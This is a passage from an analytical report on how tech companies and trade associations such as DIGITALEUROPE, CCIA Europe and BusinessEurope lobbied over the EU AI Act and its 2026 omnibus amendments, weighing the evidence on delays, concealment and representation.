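Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It entered into force on 27 July, the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

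The final law fixes the two later dates. It also bans AI systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the start of those bans. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law also gives companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

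| Demand | Who asked | The law now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI | CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE | Those dates | Met |
| At least 24 more months for all high-risk AI | BusinessEurope | 16 more months for high-risk uses, 12 for regulated products | Partly met |
| AI requirements for all regulated products to come through sector laws | DIGITALEUROPE | Machinery law amended, but the AI Act keeps a 2028 date for AI in products | Partly met |
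| A general 12-month grace period for transparency duties | CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE | Duties apply from 2 August 2026 | Refused |
| A pause in the rules for general-purpose models | CCIA Europe | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Refused |

The result for regulated products is the least certain. The regulation's full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that it amends the EU's machinery law as well as the AI Act. That suggests a change for machinery but not the general switch that DIGITALEUROPE wanted. The law firm COBALT stresses that the transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports the same start date for the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

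The delay looks more generous when compared with DIGITALEUROPE's October 2023 request for at least 48 months between the Act's entry into force and its application. The original Act gave 24 months for high-risk uses and 36 for regulated products, and the omnibus raised these to 40 and 48.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive and calls the changes meant to simplify it "more cosmetic than real". DIGITALEUROPE had warned in February that a rushed package would have this result.

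### Did the associations cause the delay?

DIGITALEUROPE told its members that the high-risk delay was a "key win". It also credited "sustained industry advocacy" for a separate Commission proposal in December 2025 to move medical devices to the sector-law route. An association that depends on membership fees has a reason to claim such successes, though its claims may still be true.

The timing gives the claim some support. Nearly 50 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on 3 July 2025, and the Commission declined to consider a general delay at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Four and a half months later, it proposed a delay for high-risk AI. Markus Beyrer, BusinessEurope's director-general, said in the association's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) that the wider package reflected "long-standing demands"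 from business owners and was "not about yielding to external pressure".

The exact match in the first row of the table is weak evidence of influence, because CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE took the two dates from the Commission's proposal. At most, they can claim that their requests after the proposal led to the removal of the mechanism for bringing the dates forward. Before the proposal, DIGITALEUROPE had instead asked for 12 months after each standard, and BusinessEurope for two full years.

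Others were pressing for the same thing. The chief executives wrote on behalf of their companies, and CCIA Europe said its call for a pause echoed appeals from governments and MEPs. The Polish presidency of the Council made simpler digital rules a priority in June 2025, and several scholars warned that the Act could slow innovation, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The standards would have been late even without the associations' complaints.

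ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* reports that on 20 November 2023, during the negotiations over the Act, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self regulation" of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. Three days later, DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories backed the governments' push for lighter rules. Here too, we can't tell from the order of the public statements whether the governments had listened to industry beforehand or wanted to protect their own AI companies.

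## Did lobbying through associations hide individual companies' influence?

Campaigners often conflate three charges against lobbying through associations: that an association conceals which company wrote or paid for a position, that a company in several associations gets several hearings, and that an association can present the interests of a few members as those of a whole industry. Each charge needs its own evidence. For example, a company that sent four papers under its own name would get four hearings without concealing anything.

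There is good evidence that the same companies lobbied on the AI Act through several channels. There is much less evidence that they used the four associations to hide their influence, because the largest companies also lobbied heavily in their own names.

### Who was speaking?

Schyns (2023) examined lobbying on the AI Act in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory. Schyns used documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests, interviews with about a dozen insiders and experts, and MEPs' published records of meetings with lobbyists. Of the 35,287 meetings on record by 16 January 2023, 1,012 concerned AI. Companies accounted for 39% of these and trade associations for 17%. Civil society groups accounted for 13%, as did academics and think tanks.

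Google had the most meetings, with 28. Microsoft had 14 and Meta 10. DOT Europe, whose board includes Big Tech companies, had nine and was the only one of the four associations in the top ten. If the companies had been using DOT Europe to hide their lobbying, we would expect it to have had more meetings than they did.

The count has large gaps, as Schyns acknowledged. Most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings at the time, and some who were required to publish them did so only after Schyns contacted them. Nobody had to report meetings with MEPs' assistants, although one assistant told Schyns that assistants and political advisers do the drafting. The missing meetings could shift the balance between companies and associations in either direction.

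In April 2022, a Google vice-president argued publicly that the AI Act's duties should fall on companies that adapt general-purpose models to risky tasks. That July, Google told the Commission in a paper that such systems "are not themselves high-risk". In an open letter to the Czech presidency of the Council that autumn, Microsoft wrote that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI. BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE argued along similar lines, but Google and Microsoft still had to make the case themselves.

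Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, covers the last year of negotiations. MEPs reported 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials reported 97, of which 84 were with companies and associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or researchers. Google had ten of the Commission meetings. These totals combine companies and associations, so we can't tell whether the associations' share changed since the earlier count.

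The study also describes documents that companies sent to national governments, including a 134-page table from Meta that set its suggested wording beside the texts of the Commission, Parliament and Council. Campaigners had to file freedom-of-information requests to get papers like this, whereas the associations had published many of their positions online. Anyone following the Act in 2023 could read what DIGITALEUROPE wanted but not what Meta was asking governments for, so in this case the secrecy of the negotiations hid more than lobbying through associations did.

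The companies kept lobbying in their own names after the Act became law. In the first half of 2025, Big Tech had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs, Marinescu reported, citing a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Amazon took part in 43 of the Commission meetings and Apple in 29, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. AI was the most lobbied topic, MLex reported in *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

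#### The BSA letter

Schyns's strongest example of indirect lobbying concerns BSA, a software trade group that Microsoft created in 1988 and that is not one of the four associations. In September 2022, BSA promoted a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary-general of the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, said that Big Tech had asked some firms in the alliance's network to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because exempting the models' developers would leave small firms with the duties.

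Allied for Startups, a network of startup associations, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. It told Schyns that it consults its member associations on all its positions, and it maintains that sponsors have no votes. BSA said the proposed duties would burden small developers as well as large ones.

This is reasonable evidence that large companies sought small companies' signatures, although it depends on the word of Toffaletti, who represents a competing association. The letter named BSA, and the sponsors of Allied for Startups are public, but a reader could not see who had recruited the small companies. Three MEPs had already complained to Parliament's president about "covert misleading ways" of lobbying by Allied for Startups and similar groups, but over a different law, the Digital Services Act. Schyns found no public follow-up.

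#### Why a company might want to hide

Research on climate policy gives some reason to expect concealment. In *Collective irresponsibility*, Toenshoff (2026) argued that companies leave unpopular lobbying to associations because customers then can't tell which member to blame. The campaign group InfluenceMap scores about 450 large companies and their associations from 0 to 100 on how well their lobbying fits the Paris climate agreement. Using these scores, Toenshoff found that the gap between a company's own score and its associations' score was about seven points wider among companies that sell to consumers. When associations took clearly unfriendly positions on climate policy, consumer brands stayed silent in about a third of cases, and other companies in about a quarter.

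Toenshoff also ran a survey experiment in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands. People became less willing to buy from a company when they read that it had lobbied against climate policy. The effect was much smaller when they read that an industry association had done so.

The company scores show a correlation but can't prove a motive, as Toenshoff accepts. Lobbying on the AI Act also doesn't fit the theory well. Google, Microsoft and Meta all serve the public directly, yet all three objected, in papers under their own names, to disclosing copyrighted training material. Perhaps they expected the papers to stay private, or thought few customers would care.

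### Several hearings for one company

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) pointed out that the ten technology companies that spent most on lobbying also worked through associations with large budgets of their own. In *Innovation or irrelevance*, SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinationals, calls the result an "echo chamber" in which officials hear the same argument from many organisations and take it for broad support.

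The campaigners' comparison of the omnibus package with lobbying papers gives the best illustration. In Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), the two groups matched the Commission's proposals on AI and data protection with requests from companies and associations:

| Commission proposal on the AI Act | Who had asked for something similar |
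|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules | CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE, Meta |
| Stop registering systems that their providers consider harmless | DIGITALEUROPE, DOT Europe |
| Allow sensitive data to be used against bias in all AI systems | Google, Information Technology Industry Council |

CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE used nearly the same words to ask for a delay of at least 12 months after standards became available. All the organisations in the table had replied to the same Commission consultation. Google belongs to both associations, so it was represented in three replies, including its own. Counting replies would therefore overestimate the number of independent respondents, though officials could correct for this by checking the associations' public member lists.

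The comparison is weaker as evidence of influence because it picks out requests that resemble the Commission's proposals and does not count those that the Commission ignored, such as Meta's request to pause the whole Act. The campaigners also concede that insurers' lobbying seems to have been decisive on one data protection rule, about decisions made entirely by computers.

The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* page lists the replies to this analysis. CCIA declined to comment and DOT Europe did not respond. The centre asked BusinessEurope only about a later report on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, so its failure to respond is not evidence about the AI Act.

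Companies can also coordinate without any visible association. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 study with LobbyControl, examined the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google and Microsoft sent governments papers that used identical wording to argue that checks for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be optional. The next draft made them optional. The campaigners conclude that the two competitors coordinated, which seems likely. An association could have supplied the wording, but the study offers no evidence of that.

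Large developers hardly needed an association to reach the people drafting the code. The chairs held separate workshops for them, which about 350 other organisations could not attend, including European companies that did not develop models. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. Google nonetheless complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

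#### A count from another law

*Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, by Silva, Vranken and Bank, counted 113 registered participants with direct ties to Alphabet, Google's parent company, at the Commission's 2024 workshop on Alphabet and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. They were 48 employees, 28 lobbying consultants, 24 lawyers and 13 people from associations to which Alphabet belonged, including CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE. The associations added to Alphabet's presence, but with fewer people than the consultants or the lawyers.

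Silva and colleagues originally reported that most participants had not disclosed such ties. They corrected this after learning that the Commission had given them incomplete documents and that many participants had declared their links. They also withdrew their accusation against CCIA after it showed them evidence that its staff had declared theirs. The article still names DIGITALEUROPE among the associations that failed to disclose, but given the correction, that claim needs independent confirmation.

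### Whose interests does an association present?

In a statement of 23 February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE responded to critics by saying it was wrong to describe the association as representing "only or primarily" Big Tech. It has 120 corporate members and 43 national associations, and says large technology companies are a small part of this membership. Each member has one vote, all corporate members pay the same fee, and members develop positions collectively.

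The numbers support part of this defence. Five Big Tech companies would hold about 3% of the votes and, at roughly €55,000 each, pay about 4% of the association's membership fees. They could not outvote the other members, and losing their fees would not ruin the association.

But members usually work out a position well before anyone votes on it. Toenshoff, who interviewed association representatives, treats an association's position as an average of what its members want, weighted by how much time and effort each puts into persuading the others. Even when members have equal votes, a company with several AI policy specialists has an advantage because it can comment on every draft, while a hearing-aid maker may have nobody to spare.

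DIGITALEUROPE concentrates its resources on the subjects that receive the most top-priority votes from its members. In its member survey for 2026, implementation of the AI Act received 66 of these votes from 138 members, far more than a handful of large companies could have cast, so interest in it extended beyond Big Tech.

The survey does not show what those 66 members wanted the association to say. A maker of medical devices and a developer of language models could both choose the AI Act and want opposite things from it. Outsiders also cannot see who voted for what, who wrote the first draft of a position paper, or which objections the staff set aside.

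One disagreement did come to light, between Microsoft and Google. In October 2023, when the negotiators were considering a separate tier for the most capable models, Microsoft asked them to regulate only that tier, while Google asked them to reject it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say that all the Big Tech companies belong to DIGITALEUROPE, which opposed the tier. Someone who knew only the association's position would not have known that Microsoft had asked for nearly the opposite.

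How well DIGITALEUROPE represents the wider industry therefore depends on the subject. Many industries supported its request on AI in regulated products. On general-purpose models, its proposals favoured the developers over the small firms that the European Digital SME Alliance represents, and no association could accurately claim to speak for the whole technology industry.

Clearer cases of a few interests posing as many come from outside the four associations. ACT, a group that claims to represent app developers, confirmed in 2023 that Apple provided half of its $13.5 million budget, according to Silva and colleagues. ACT told SOMO that any suggestion that sponsors have input into its positions is "false and misleading". In 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked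 for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it.

#### When companies prefer to go alone

*Why firms lobby more alone than collectively* (2026), which used a survey of large companies in Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, helps to explain why Google appears so often under its own name. It found that companies tended to lobby alone when they wanted benefits mostly for themselves, and it found some evidence that disputes within an industry had the same effect. Google and Microsoft disagreed over the top tier of models, and an association can't easily settle that kind of dispute in both members' favour.

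*Economic globalization and the fracturing of business interest representation* drew on almost 14,000 contacts between senior Commission staff, businesses and NGOs, and found that globalisation encourages companies to lobby individually. The article presents this trend as worrying because individual companies tend to focus on their own short-term survival, while an association has to reconcile its members' interests. If that is right, driving companies out of associations would make lobbying easier to trace but might also make it more selfish.

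### What campaigners want to change

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory demand a legally binding register. This would make declared budgets more reliable, but it would not show who wrote an association's position or what each member paid.

Requiring trade associations to name their largest contributors, as charities and think tanks already must, would close part of that gap. The rule would expose a group that depends on one company, as ACT depends on Apple. It would reveal little about DIGITALEUROPE, where a full membership fee is about 0.6% of income, far below the register's threshold of 10% of the budget. DOT Europe's 21 members would also fall below the threshold if they all paid the same amount.

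Campaigners also want the EU to open up trilogues, and thousands of people signed the two groups' petition for this. Secrecy favours lobbyists with good contacts. On 13 October 2023, for example, Microsoft sent governments a paper responding to the plan for a top tier of models, four days before the press reported the plan. But negotiators may find it harder to make concessions in public, and open trilogues still wouldn't reveal lobbyists' private contacts with national governments. An EU official told Schyns that the EU can't regulate those contacts because they are "a 100% responsibility of each member state".

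Another demand is that the Commission stop giving industry privileged access, such as the separate workshops on the code of practice. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that those workshops could be seen as a compromise, since the Commission had also included civil society, which the Act did not require. Officials need technical information from the companies that build the models, but they could get it in meetings with published minutes. Other participants in the code say they never received any minutes.

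The most far-reaching proposal is a "lobby firewall" to protect decisions on digital rights from Big Tech, modelled on the EU's limits on contact with the tobacco industry. LobbyControl admits that the EU applies the tobacco rules "very imperfectly". Associations that represent both Big Tech and other companies would make a technology firewall even harder to design. If it covered DIGITALEUROPE, it would also restrict Renault and Sonova, but if it did not, Big Tech could still lobby through the association.
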